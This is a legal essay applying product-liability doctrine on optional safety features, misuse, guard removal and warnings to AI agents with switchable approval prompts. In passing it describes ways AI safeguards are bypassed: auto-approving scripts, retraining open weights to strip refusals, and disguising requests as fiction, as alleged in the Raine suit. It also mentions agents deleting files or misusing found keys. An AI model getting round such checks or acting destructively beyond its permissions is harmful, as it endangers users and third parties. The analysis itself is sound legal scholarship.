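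On Smith's reading, a developer satisfies the safe-use condition by pointing to isolated machines as a safe place to run the agent. On the *Passante* majority's reading, a judge would also want to know where customers normally run it. The developer's documentation could help either side. Anthropic's advice to use bypass mode only in isolated environments is evidence that a safe use exists, but also an admission that other uses are dangerous. If the company's records showed many customers ignoring the advice, its position would resemble that of the ramp's manufacturer.

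### Rental buyers

*Fasolas* extended the *Scarangella* rule to buyers who pass a product on to the public. Elias Fasolas rented a Bobcat loader with an open cab and a soil bucket for two days to clear land on his family's property. A nine-foot tree, still rooted, slid past the bucket into the cab and crushed him to death. Bobcat sold a kit with a thick plastic door that could have enclosed the cab, but the rental company, Taylor, had not bought it. The kit cost $800 to $1,000, and the loader about $22,000.

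The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the loader was reasonably safe "to be put in the rental market" and refused to give an instruction on *Scarangella*. The jury awarded $1 million and assigned half the fault to Taylor and a quarter to each of two Bobcat companies. An appeals court upheld the result, ruling that the *Scarangella* exception never applies when the buyer is a rental company, because the company has no control over its customers and its purchasing agent runs no personal risk.

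The Court of Appeals reversed that decision in May 2019 and ordered a new trial for the Bobcat companies. DiFiore reasoned that renting is only how a machine reaches its user, so a judge should consider the jobs Taylor expected its customers to do. A rental company may be able to control the risk by choosing its customers and asking what they plan to do. Taylor's staff testified that they did ask and turned away people with unsuitable jobs. DiFiore also rejected the idea that the buyer must be in personal danger. Taylor could be sued over its customers' injuries, so it had a financial reason to care about their safety, whereas workers' compensation law had shielded Huntington from direct liability to Scarangella. The court held only that a sale to a rental company does not rule out the exception, and it did not decide whether Bobcat met the three conditions.

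Rivera, the only dissenter, would have looked at what the renter knew. She wrote that a rental company is poorly placed to weigh the risks because it does not use the machine and can't control what happens after it leaves the shop. She added that Taylor itself seemed poorly informed. Its employees' testimony suggested they had learned about the door only after the accident, and the checklist Bobcat's distributor went through on delivery did not mention the door by name. Someone who rents a machine for a weekend and gets a five-minute explanation cannot make the assessment that the law normally expects of a manufacturer. Rivera argued that if Bobcat wanted to rely on the user's choice, it could have required Taylor by contract to give renters the necessary information.

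### The New Jersey view

New Jersey's highest court had taken a much stricter view in 1972. John Bexiga, an 18-year-old high school student, was working nights at a factory when the foreman moved him to a punch press he had never used before. About once every ten seconds, he placed a metal disc in the press by hand and pushed a foot pedal to bring down the ram. After about 270 discs, he reached in to straighten one just as his foot went to the pedal, and the ram crushed his hand. The press had no guard. Manufacturers customarily left guards to the factories that bought the presses, but Bexiga's expert testified that the factories "almost never" installed them.

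In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp* (1972), Justice Proctor wrote for a unanimous court that the public interest did not allow a manufacturer to leave the fitting of safety guards "to the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". A jury may find a design defective if the machine creates an unreasonable risk without a guard and the manufacturer could feasibly fit one, unless the guard would make the machine unusable for its intended purposes. The court also refused to count the injured operator's own slip against him, because the guard's purpose was to protect people from such slips. Someone who approves an AI system's dangerous command after a long run of harmless ones could make much the same argument.

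*Bexiga* and *Biss* are more similar than they look. Proctor agreed that the manufacturer didn't have to supply guardrails, because different jobs needed different ones. He objected to the lack of a two-button switch that would keep both of the operator's hands away from the ram, since the evidence suggested that it suited every normal use. He added that if an unusual job made the switch inconvenient, there was no evidence that the operator couldn't turn it off for that job, which is close to describing a risk setting with a cautious default.

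The same distinction can apply to an agent's safeguards. Hardly anyone needs an agent to erase a home folder without asking, so a court following *Bexiga* would expect the developer to build in a confirmation prompt. Whether an agent should have internet access depends on the job, so the argument from *Biss* favours letting the user decide.

States remain divided. FBT Gibbons' *When Buyers Choose and Manufacturers Pay* (2026), a survey for defence lawyers, lists New Jersey, Minnesota and Alabama among the strict states and associates the *Scarangella* approach with New York, Iowa, Missouri and Indiana. Michigan and some others simply apply the risk-utility test to the missing option. This classification is open to argument. FBT Gibbons reads a 2016 federal decision on Iowa law, *Parks v. Ariens*, as excusing the maker only if the product has several uses and the safety feature would impair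 some of them. But ALFA International treats that limit as Minnesota's rule and reports that the *Parks* court noted that it was not widely accepted.

### Three buyers of the same agent

Suppose a developer sells the same agent to three kinds of buyer in New York, and the agent has a mode that never asks for approval. The agent does damage in that mode, and the injured person argues that the developer should not have let anyone turn off the approval prompts.

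| Buyer | Knowledge | Safe normal use | Ability to weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with a security team | Met | Probably met | Met |
| Consumer | Usually fails | Probably met | Usually fails |
| Platform serving the public | Met by the platform, but often not by its customers | Probably met | Fails unless the platform controls how customers use the agent |

The firm closely resembles the employer in *Campos v. Crown Equipment Corp* (2002), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. A worker injured his foot in an accident with a forklift that had no reversing alarm or warning lights. His employer had used forklifts for years and had once fitted an alarm to another one, so it knew about the option. The court said it did not need to examine how well the employer had weighed the risk, because the employer was still better placed to do so than the manufacturer. It also accepted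 that forklifts without alarms could work safely in places without pedestrians. If the firm's security team has tested the agent and chosen the loose mode, the developer is therefore probably protected from design-defect liability, even if the team chose badly.

The developer's defence is weaker if an employee turned on the mode without consulting the team, because that employee may not know what the team knows. By contrast, Clifford decided about the alarm for his whole company, and an administrator who sets the mode for every employee does something similar. The defence is stronger if the firm ordered a special version built to its own design. FBT Gibbons notes that some states protect a maker that follows the buyer's plans, unless the plans are so obviously dangerous that no reasonable maker would follow them.

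The knowledge condition usually fails for consumers because they do not know the product and its use thoroughly. In machinery cases, it commonly fails because the buyer did not know about the safety option. New York courts have refused to excuse a tractor manufacturer that could not show the buyer knew about the option, adding that a buyer unaware of it could not have weighed it. A person who has just turned off an agent's prompts knows that prompts exist, but few consumers can tell what an agent might do with the passwords stored on their computer. Someone who never opened the menu and received the loose mode by default has made no decision for the developer to rely on.

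Some consumers know enough about a product's risks to lose a design-defect claim. The court in *Scarangella* cited an earlier case in which a motorcyclist sued over the lack of crash bars and lost. He was an experienced racer who had removed the bars from a previous motorcycle. A professional programmer who uses an agent at home might lose for the same reason. The web designer in the florist's case falls between the programmer and the ordinary consumer. The answer may differ outside New York. Ausness found courts using four approaches to optional safety features on household products, one of which judges the product as sold, without the option.

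The platform might be the web designer's hosting company, which supplies the agent to thousands of customers. After *Fasolas*, the developer can argue that the platform weighed the risks for them. The defence lawyer Rubenstein (2023), in *The NY Court of Appeals Addresses "Optional Safety Equipment"*, describes such buyers as quasi "learned intermediaries", experts who assess the risks for the product's users. The argument is weakest on whether the platform was able to make that assessment. Taylor's staff said they asked each customer about the job. A platform that signs people up automatically doesn't know what they will do with the agent, so it can hardly weigh the risks of each use. It would be better placed to do so if it allowed the loose mode only on test sites with no outside connections.

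The platform may also have left the choice to its customers. Because Taylor decided not to buy the doors, Fasolas could not choose one. The hosting company, however, gave the web designer a working switch. The designer gave up the safeguard, so the court would probably have to ask what the designer knew. Under Rivera's approach, it would ask that in either case.

All three cases depend on knowledge because, under the *Scarangella* exception, responsibility moves to whoever understands the risk better. With agents, the user and the developer often each understand only part of it. The user knows which files are valuable, whether there are backups and what the passwords unlock. The developer knows how often the agent misreads an instruction, from tests and reports the user has never seen. The outcome may therefore depend on which kind of ignorance led to the accident. If the florist's site went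 down because the designer had left an old address in a file, the designer was better placed to prevent it. If the agent regularly treats any address it finds as a permitted target, probably only the developer knew.

### Guards made of software

Cost was a serious argument against adding safeguards in the machinery cases, but it is a weaker one for software. Bobcat's door added about 4% to the price of the loader, and the lock in *Passante* would have added more than half to the price of the ramp. Once a developer has written a check that stops an agent from deleting a drive, putting it in every copy costs almost nothing. A classifier that reviews each action does use computing power, and every prompt takes up somebody's time. But a developer that left out a simple check will have to defend the omission mainly by showing that the check made the agent less useful. Under New Jersey's instructions,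 a product is not reasonably safe unless its maker has reduced the risks as far as its continued usefulness allows, which is hard to show when the missing safeguard is a few lines of code.

A developer can also change a safeguard after the sale. Courts traditionally judge a design as it was when the product left the seller's hands, which made sense for a bus that the manufacturer might never see again. But developers keep updating agents, and a court may treat each update as a new design and judge it by what the developer knew when releasing it. Carmakers have already used software updates to recall driving profiles. A developer that learns from incident reports that one of its modes is causing damage will find it hard to argue that it could do nothing for existing customers.

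Updates can also make a buyer's knowledge outdated. Suppose a firm's security team assessed Claude Code shortly before auto mode became the default and did not look at it again. The team may have known nothing about the new setting, even though it knew the old one thoroughly. To rely on the team's judgment after the change, Anthropic would have to show that the team knew what had changed and could still have chosen the old setting.

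## Misuse, alteration and switched-off safeguards

A developer accused of designing an unsafe agent often argues that the user misused or altered it. This argument is hardest to judge when the user did more than change a setting the developer supplied but less than rewrite the agent's code. American courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about workers hurt by machines after someone removed the guards.

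### What misuse does in a lawsuit

Evidence of misuse can help a defendant show that the product had no defect, that the defect did not cause the harm, or that the injured person should receive less compensation.

In *Role of Misuse in Products Liability Litigation*, Fischer (1979) gives the example of a driver who tows a car with jumper cables. The cables snap because they are copper, which conducts electricity well but is weak under tension. A reasonable maker who knew that some people would try this would still sell the cables, so they aren't defective. The injured person has to prove a defect, so Fischer thinks courts are wrong to treat misuse as a defence that the maker must prove.

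In another of his examples, a soda bottle has a hidden flaw that could make it explode. Somebody drinks the soda safely, then uses the empty bottle to pry two heavy objects apart and is injured when it breaks. The bottle was defective only because it might explode, so a court may well find that the defect did not legally cause the injury. Likewise, an agent that deletes whole drives without asking may be defective, but that defect would not help a user who set the agent to flood a rival's website and then had to pay for the damage.

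If a defect in the product caused the harm, misuse can still reduce the award under comparative fault, which divides damages according to each party's percentage of blame.

Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, describe two American defences that defeat a claim entirely. One applies when the injured person's misuse of the product caused the injury and the maker could not have foreseen that misuse. The other applies when the product had materially changed since leaving the maker's control and the change caused the injury. Only the misuse defence, as they state it, depends on foreseeability, so a developer is much better off if a court classifies the user's conduct as alteration.

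### What makes misuse foreseeable

Foreseeable misuse is use that goes against a product's instructions but that the maker should have expected and designed for or warned about. Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third)* covers it indirectly, because its test of a reasonable alternative design is limited to foreseeable risks. The 1997 draft of the section, quoted in Steenson's *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (1998), applies much the same test to missing instructions and warnings. According to In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, the comments to the section extend these duties to foreseeable misuse, alteration and modification. The comments don't give the injured person a separate claim. Misuse matters only in deciding whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the injury and how much of the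 blame the injured person bears.

A maker need not imagine everything that could go wrong. One court quoted in the magazine excluded "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination". A standard for machine tools refers to conduct that may result from "readily predictable human behavior". Court rulings on what is foreseeable are still hard to predict. Courts have found it foreseeable that teenagers would pour cologne on a candle to scent it, and that people would disable a machine's safety devices, but not that someone would hurl a beer bottle at a utility pole. They have disagreed about young people who rock a vending machine until it falls on them.

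A maker's choices can make misuse easier to foresee. People are more likely to alter a product that is awkward to use as sold, as an agent that asked for approval every few seconds could be. Marketing that shows unsafe use also invites more of it, and an advertisement showing an agent at work while its owner slept could have that effect. As accident reports accumulate, misuse that nobody predicted at launch becomes foreseeable, and a maker that does nothing may then be liable for failing to warn existing customers or fix the product. AI developers often have better information about how people use their products than machine makers did. Anthropic, for example, measured how many Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode.

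Foreseeability does not settle every case, however. Cars foreseeably go off cliffs sometimes, as Fischer points out, but a carmaker isn't liable for failing to build one that survives the fall. Conversely, someone who commutes in a concrete truck uses it in a way nobody would predict, but can still recover damages if a hidden flaw makes the brakes fail. Someone who used a coding agent for a bizarre purpose could still complain if it deleted files in read-only mode.

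### The guard-removal cases

The rule that most helps makers comes from the New York Court of Appeals' *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co.* (1980). Reed-Prentice had sold a plastic molding machine to Plastic Jewel. A gate with a clear window covered the area where the molds closed, and the machine would not run with the gate open. Plastic Jewel couldn't mold beads onto a continuous nylon cord with the gate intact, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the window. In October 1971 Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old about three weeks into the job, somehow got his hand through the hole, and the molds closed on it.

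Reed-Prentice knew about the holes because its representatives had seen two altered machines at the plant before the sale. In a letter, the company complained about the missing part of the window but refused to change the gate. A jury assigned it 40% of the liability. Chief Judge Cooke's court dismissed the claim, reasoning that foreseeability is "inapposite" when a buyer consciously bypasses a built-in safety feature. The court said a screwdriver maker must expect people to pry open lids with its product, but no manufacturer has to make safety features that are impossible to circumvent.

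Judge Fuchsberg, dissenting, noted that this was the fourth such machine Plastic Jewel had bought and that the company had cut the same hole in the other three. Controls that kept both of the operator's hands busy would have cost $200 on a $28,000 machine. He would have upheld the verdict for negligent entrustment, supplying something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. His theory may suit AI services better than a machine sold once, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers supplies it again in every session and can cut off a customer it knows is misusing it.

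New York's courts soon limited the *Robinson* rule. Mutual Paper had taken the overhead guards off two of its eight forklifts so that they could drive into trucks, and company rules barred those two from warehouse work. In June 1975 Pablo Lopez used one in the warehouse anyway, on a shipping clerk's instructions. A roll of paper fell on his head and left him quadriplegic. The majority in the Appellate Division's *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1985) sent the design claim against the forklift's maker, Clark, to a jury because the guard came off easily and the forklift was more versatile without it. The Court of Appeals' *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986) affirmed that decision, citing evidence that Clark had "purposefully manufactured" the forklift to permit use without its guard, but neither court found Clark liable.

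A movable guard does not by itself bring a case within *Lopez*. In *Barnes v. Pine Tree Machinery*, the guard swung on a hinge for cleaning and maintenance, but the injured worker lost because there was no evidence that the machine did more without the guard or that the maker had designed it to run unguarded. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a later claim that failed for a similar reason.

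In *Jones v. Ryobi, Ltd* (1994), the Eighth Circuit held under Missouri law that a seller is not liable when someone else's modification makes a safe product unsafe, even if the seller could foresee the modification. Jones worked at a printing press that came with a guard and a switch that stopped the press if anyone opened the guard. Someone had removed the guard and disabled the switch, a common practice in the industry because it saved a few seconds whenever the operator adjusted the wheels that eject the paper. Jones knew the danger, but her supervisor pressed her to make the adjustments with the press running, and it crushed her left hand.

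Judge Heaney, dissenting, cited a witness from a former distributor who said that nearly 98% of the machines he saw had no guard. Heaney took this as evidence that the press could not work efficiently as sold. An expert had also testified that the design invited removal of the guard. New York's highest court later accepted a related argument. New York Appellate Digest's *A Third-Party's Removal of a Safety Device Did Not Require Summary Judgment* reports that a manufacturer could not have a claim dismissed just because someone had removed a safety device, since there was evidence that a defect in the device had led to its removal.

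Even where removing a guard defeats the design claim, the maker may still have had a duty to warn. Luis Liriano was 17 and had worked at a supermarket for a week when an unguarded meat grinder caught his hand. His employer had received the grinder with a guard, but nothing on the machine said to use it only with the guard attached. In 1998 New York's highest court ruled that a substantial modification does not rule out a failure-to-warn claim. The Second Circuit then upheld the verdict against the maker in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*, where jurors had put 5% of the blame on the maker and 95% on the employer. The court reasoned that a new worker who knows a grinder is dangerous may still not know that a guard exists and that he can ask for it. Similarly, an employee whose manager has turned off an AI agent's approval prompts may not know that the agent can ask for approval before acting.

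Someone who removes a guard despite a clear warning has a much weaker claim. In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corp* (1999), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, Hood was doing home repairs and unscrewed the blade guards from his new saw because they blocked a cut. The saw and its manual carried at least seven warnings against using it without the guards. He kept working, and the blade flew off and took part of his thumb. Chief Judge Wilkinson ruled for the maker but distinguished Hood's conduct from the "inevitable inattention" that warnings cannot prevent. Approving a dangerous command by reflex is that kind of inattention, but deliberately disabling a safeguard is more like what Hood did, unless the developer provided the option to disable it.

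### From choosing to altering

Choosing a mode that the developer offers most closely resembles the situation in *Lopez*. A user who selects Claude Code's bypass mode or Antigravity's Turbo mode does not alter the product, because the developer designed it to run that way. The alteration defence should therefore fail, though the developer could still argue under *Scarangella* that an informed buyer had weighed the risk.

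Suppose instead that a user leaves the prompts on but writes a script that approves each one automatically. The agent then works much as it would in a mode without prompts, but the user has defeated a safeguard, as Plastic Jewel did when it cut the hole. The developer's defence would be weaker if the prompts had been so frequent that few people could work with them, because a court might then consider the prompts badly designed.

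Broad permissions are harder to classify because permission rules exist for users to loosen, but the user decides how broad each rule is. Someone who approves every Python program in advance has used the feature as designed but removed most of its protection. Under *Barnes*, the injured person would need evidence that the developer meant people to run the agent with rules that broad, such as a sample rule in its documentation. Showing that the developer let users change the rules would not be enough. A powerful password raises a different problem because it usually comes from another company. PocketOS did not alter Cursor by leaving one in a file, so Cursor would have to argue that PocketOS was careless.

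Ignoring usage terms does not change the product either. A developer relying on its terms would have to treat them as instructions, and Fischer agrees that if a product is safe when used under adequate instructions, disobeying them does not make it defective. He also describes a case in which a lawn mower slipped into gear and hit a child while its owner emptied the grass bag. The manual said not to leave the mower unattended with the engine running but did not explain why, so the court would not let the maker use the manual to show misuse. A prohibition deep in a contract is a much weaker warning than the labels on Hood's saw, especially if the software lets users do the prohibited thing without alerting them.

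The clearest alteration is a change to a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. A court following *Robinson* would probably protect the developer even if the developer had expected such retraining. The injured person could reply that publishing weights invites people to change them, which makes the refusals more like Clark's removable guard. But a developer can want people to adapt its model to new tasks without intending it to run without safeguards. Some newer statutes define which modifications shift liability to the person who made them.

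People can also bypass a safeguard with words alone, for example by presenting a forbidden request as research for a novel. This resembles *Robinson* because they bypass the safeguard consciously, but they don't alter the system, just as the user who talked a dealership's chatbot into offering a $1 car didn't alter the chatbot.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

OpenAI has made the bypass argument in a suit by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that in a November 2025 filing in the California Superior Court in San Francisco, OpenAI attributed the harm, to the extent that it had any cause, to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

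OpenAI argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, but he had repeatedly disguised his intentions. In response, the family and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

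OpenAI's defence is worded so that it can argue misuse in all three ways. Its claim that the use was unforeseeable supports an argument that the product had no defect. In the filing, as quoted by Futurism, OpenAI also says that Raine's misuse "caused or contributed to" the harm "in whole or in part", which would support either a complete defence on causation or a reduction in damages.

"Unforeseeable" will be the hardest part for OpenAI to defend. Filters for conversations about suicide are meant for people in distress, and a developer can expect some of them to hide their intentions. OpenAI could rely on the reasoning in *Robinson*, which a California court need not follow, but Reed-Prentice's gate had made the accident impossible until somebody cut through it. If a teenager could get past ChatGPT's filters by rewording his messages, the family can argue that the filters were already inadequate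 when OpenAI released them. The referrals to help could support either side. They served as warnings, but they also suggest that the system had detected a danger and continued the conversation.

By early December 2026, it appears that no court had ruled on the misuse defence and OpenAI had not settled with the Raine family. Other plaintiffs have kept suing OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examined eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in October.

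### Misusing a setting the developer offered

ChatGPT did not offer Raine a setting that turned its filters off. If a developer does offer such a setting, an injured person can soundly argue that using it is not alteration, but it can still be misuse. In *Lopez*, Clark built the guard to come off so that the forklift could enter trucks, but Lopez was working in a warehouse when the roll fell. The New York Court of Appeals left the jury to decide whether the forklift was reasonably safe for the uses Clark intended or should have anticipated, and did not decide that every use without the guard was proper.

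When people use a mode outside its intended purpose, the developer may have to show that it took reasonable steps to prevent this. Lopez proposed an interlock that would have stopped the forklift's forks from rising above the driver's head while the guard was off. Similarly, an agent's bypass mode, which lets it act without asking permission, could work only when the software can confirm that it is running on an isolated machine. Someone harmed by a bypass-mode session on an ordinary laptop could argue that Anthropic should have enforced its own advice about isolated environments.

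Justice Rubin, who dissented in the New York Appellate Division, thought Lopez was asking too much because Clark had supplied a guard that would have prevented the accident. He took *Robinson* to mean that a maker need not add a backup for people who leave the guard off. He acknowledged that New Jersey's courts may require a backup where normal work involves removing the guard often. Many agent users would be in that position if they turned the prompts off for one job and needed them again for the next. A developer would therefore have a better chance before a judge who shared Rubin's view than before a New Jersey court.

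Some uses of an offered setting are so remote from its purpose that the misuse defence should succeed. Suppose a user sets a coding agent to act without asking permission and connects it to the pumps that dose a fish farm's tanks with medicine. If the developer sold the agent only for writing software and had no sign that anyone would do this, the agent would be no more defective than jumper cables that fail when used as a tow rope. The defence gets weaker as the advertised purpose gets broader, so a developer that promotes its agent as able to handle any task on a computer would struggle to argue that an unexpected task was misuse.

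The florist's case is closer to *Lopez*. The web designer used the no-asking mode for web work, the job the hosting company supplied it for. If the instructions reserved that mode for test sites with no outside connections, the designer ignored them. But the developer could easily foresee that someone would test a checkout page on the open internet, and it could have blocked outside traffic whenever the prompts were off. The designer's disobedience would strengthen the florist's negligence claim against the designer, but it would not be a complete defense to the florist's claim against the developer.

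## Warnings and the learned intermediary rule

Developers that let people switch off a safeguard usually warn them first, as Anthropic does when a user first starts Claude Code's bypass mode. If something goes wrong, the developer will say the user knew the risk, while the injured person will say the warning was too vague or never reached anyone who needed it. The dispute gets harder to resolve when a business stands between the developer and the injured person, because the developer may have warned only the business. American courts handle that situation with the learned intermediary rule, which they developed for prescription drugs.

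### What a warning must do

A product can be defective because it lacks a proper warning, even if its design is sound. According to the California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), a warning informs people of hazards they don't know about, so that they can avoid the product or use it more carefully. In most states, a maker is liable only for dangers it knew or could have known about.

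An adequate warning has to reach people before they take the risk and make clear what could happen, how serious it would be and how to prevent it. It does not have to describe every possible accident. Hood, who unscrewed the guards from his new saw, complained that the labels didn't mention that the blade might fly off. The court found the labels clear enough and thought that listing every possible mishap would make a manual unreadable. By that standard, a notice that an agent can run any command without asking may be enough for a user whose files it deletes, but may not be for someone in PocketOS's position, because readers may not realise that the agent could take a key from an unrelated file and use it on another company's servers.

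A maker need not warn of an obvious danger. In California, this includes dangers that only a trained user would recognise. The *Webb* opinion describes the case of a certified technician who heated air-conditioning pipes and was exposed to a harmful gas. He lost his claim because people in his trade generally knew of the risk, whether or not he did. The court ruled this way partly because it worried that people who keep reading warnings about things they already know will start to ignore all warnings. Users of AI agents similarly stop reading approval prompts.

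Most programmers know what a delete command does, so an AI agent's developer hardly needs to warn them about it. But the developer may need to tell them how often the agent misreads instructions.

The florist could also bring a warning claim, although nobody was in a position to warn the florist. The florist would argue that a better warning would have led the web designer to keep the prompts on or check the address. The developer could cite the evidence that users approve nearly everything, which suggests that the designer would have gone ahead anyway. But that answer would weaken the developer's defense to the design claim. Under a comment in the *Restatement (Third)*, warnings are no substitute for a reasonably safe design, and a developer that has argued that its users ignore warnings can't easily rely on a warning to defend its design.

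### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

A maker must normally warn the people who will use its product, but for prescription drugs and many medical devices it must warn the doctor instead. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (Groban, 2024), the maker must tell the doctor about any risk that is more than negligible and that the medical profession doesn't already know. The doctor then decides what the patient needs to know to make an informed choice. If the maker has given the doctor this warning and the doctor says nothing to the patient, the patient can sue the doctor but not the maker.

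The doctor is the learned intermediary, an expert whom the maker may warn instead of the person exposed to the risk. Courts give doctors this role because doctors can understand technical information about a treatment and know the patient's needs. A patient who read the same information alone might refuse a treatment that would save their life.

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from a mid-1960s case that a drug company lost, reprinted in Go Syfert's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish*. Cornish took Aralen, a drug widely used for arthritis, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a side effect that harmed only a few unusually sensitive people. Some courts had accepted this argument for over-the-counter goods, because a label does little for buyers who don't know they are allergic. The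 Eighth Circuit thought a prescription drug was different, because a doctor who knew the symptoms could watch for them. The learned intermediary therefore began as a reason to require a warning and only later became best known as a defence.

In 1960 Sterling added the risk to the product cards that its sales representatives gave doctors, but the evidence allowed the jury to find that doctors did not regularly consult the cards. The company did not write to all doctors until January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug. A developer that mentions a new hazard only in an update's release notes has done little more than Sterling did by revising its cards.

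*Himes* dealt with inadequate warnings to doctors. Michelle Himes had electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to cause a seizure, 26 times after at least nine drugs had failed to relieve her depression. She said that the therapy caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the device, had not disclosed those risks to her doctor. She argued that a maker that fails to warn the doctor must warn the patient directly. The court held instead that the maker still owes its warning to the doctor, but that the patient can sue if the maker fails to give it.

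The patient must then prove that the poor warning caused the injury. Himes's doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even knowing the risks, and a federal trial judge ended the case on that ground. The California court, answering a question from the Ninth Circuit, held that a patient can still win because the final decision belongs to the patient. She must show that the doctor would have relayed a stronger warning to her and that a prudent person in her position would then have declined the treatment despite the doctor's advice. Her own testimony that she would have refused is not enough, because she gives it with hindsight. Groban acknowledged that a prudent patient might rarely refuse a last-resort treatment that the doctor believes is necessary to save the patient's life.

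Steven Boranian has since complained on a blog for defence lawyers that plaintiffs are trying to stretch the decision. The court limited its prudent-person test to drugs and medical devices, so nobody knows whether a California judge would use it for software. If one did, an employee harmed by an agent their employer had configured would have to show that the employer would have passed on a stronger warning. The employee would also have to show that a prudent employee would then have refused to use the agent in that mode, though employees are seldom as free to refuse as patients are.

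Drug makers can lose some of the rule's protection when they advertise directly to patients. Wyeth advertised Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin, to women as well as to doctors. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a company that advertises a prescription drug to consumers must warn them too, although following the federal rules on such advertising will usually satisfy that duty. A company that advertises to patients is also able to warn them about a drug's dangers. Few other states have adopted this exception, but its reasoning suits AI agents, which developers promote heavily to the public.

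### When an expert configures the machine

Unlike a pill, a complex machine needs someone to configure and operate it, and that person often isn't the buyer. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Owens (2017) considered which of the two the maker must warn.

Intuitive Surgical sold a da Vinci, a robot that surgeons control remotely, to Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. The hospital decided which surgeons could use it and required two supervised operations first. Dr. Scott Bildsten, who had removed at least 80 prostates by open surgery, had completed both before he operated on Fred Taylor in 2008. Intuitive advised surgeons to begin with simple cases, choosing patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and three earlier surgeries on his lower abdomen, and Bildsten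 did not tilt him steeply because of his weight. Taylor's rectal wall tore during the operation. Afterwards he was incontinent and could not walk without help, and he died about four years later.

Taylor's side settled with the doctors and the hospital, which left Intuitive, the maker, as the only defendant. A jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. Washington's Supreme Court threw out that verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital. The state's product liability statute requires adequate warnings "with the product", and the hospital had bought the product. Owens reasoned that a hospital cannot decide who is fit to use a dangerous machine unless it knows the dangers. A surgeon is an intermediary between the maker and the patient, but has no duty to inform the hospital.

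Morrison Foerster's *Expanding Duties, Eroding Protections* objects that the court found this duty in the statute after admitting that the text did not state it explicitly. Other states have different statutes, so their courts may not follow the decision. On a retrial, Intuitive could still argue that Bildsten's own negligence had cut off the company's liability.

Companies that use AI agents divide decisions much as Harrison did. An administrator decides which employees may use a mode that never asks for approval, and the employees decide what to do with it. A developer that shows its warning only to the employees has not warned the administrator, and if an organisation accepts Claude Code's bypass-mode warning on its employees' behalf, the employees have not been warned. On Owens's reasoning, the developer should not assume that the administrator and the employees will inform each other.

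Experts also need warnings they can understand. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation of the Therac-25, a software-controlled radiation machine, described six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. At a Texas clinic in 1986, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The operator, used to harmless interruptions, pressed the key to proceed, and the beam struck the patient a second time. The patient later died of his injuries. A trained operator cannot exercise judgment if the one dangerous message looks like dozens of trivial ones. Similarly, an approval prompt that shows a command but not its consequences does not help the user tell a dangerous command from a harmless one.

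### Suppliers that rely on the buyer

Outside medicine, a supplier has more to prove if it wants to rely on its buyer to give the warning. William Webb, a warehouse worker and truck driver, handled asbestos cement pipe between 1969 and 1979. The pipe, made by Johns-Manville, the largest American maker of asbestos products, carried no warning label. In 2011 Webb learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. He sued Special Electric, a broker that had supplied Johns-Manville with crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos. Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn such a knowledgeable buyer.

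In *Webb*, the California Supreme Court formally adopted the sophisticated intermediary rule. A supplier can leave it to the buyer to warn later users if the supplier proves two things:

1. It adequately warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually relied on the buyer to pass on the warning, and this was reasonable.

A supplier can more reasonably rely on a buyer to warn users when the danger is modest, the buyer is likely to do so, and the supplier has no effective way to reach users itself. The court gave the example of a ski-binding maker that had told a rental shop which boots were incompatible with its bindings and how to treat them. The maker had done enough because it had no practical way to warn each skier and the shop had its own legal duty to its customers.

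Special Electric never tried to show that it had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but no evidence showed that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other types, and one of Special Electric's salespeople had told customers that crocidolite was safer. The court restored a jury verdict that put 18% of the fault on Special Electric and 49% on Johns-Manville. Similarly, a business may know that AI agents make mistakes but not know the worst mistakes a particular agent tends to make.

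Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result but thought the rule was too generous to suppliers. In her view, a supplier should either warn the buyer or know that the buyer is actually aware of the danger, because including a warning with a sale costs so little. She added that information technology may now let suppliers reach people further down the chain. Many agent developers can do this by showing a message on the screen when someone changes a setting.

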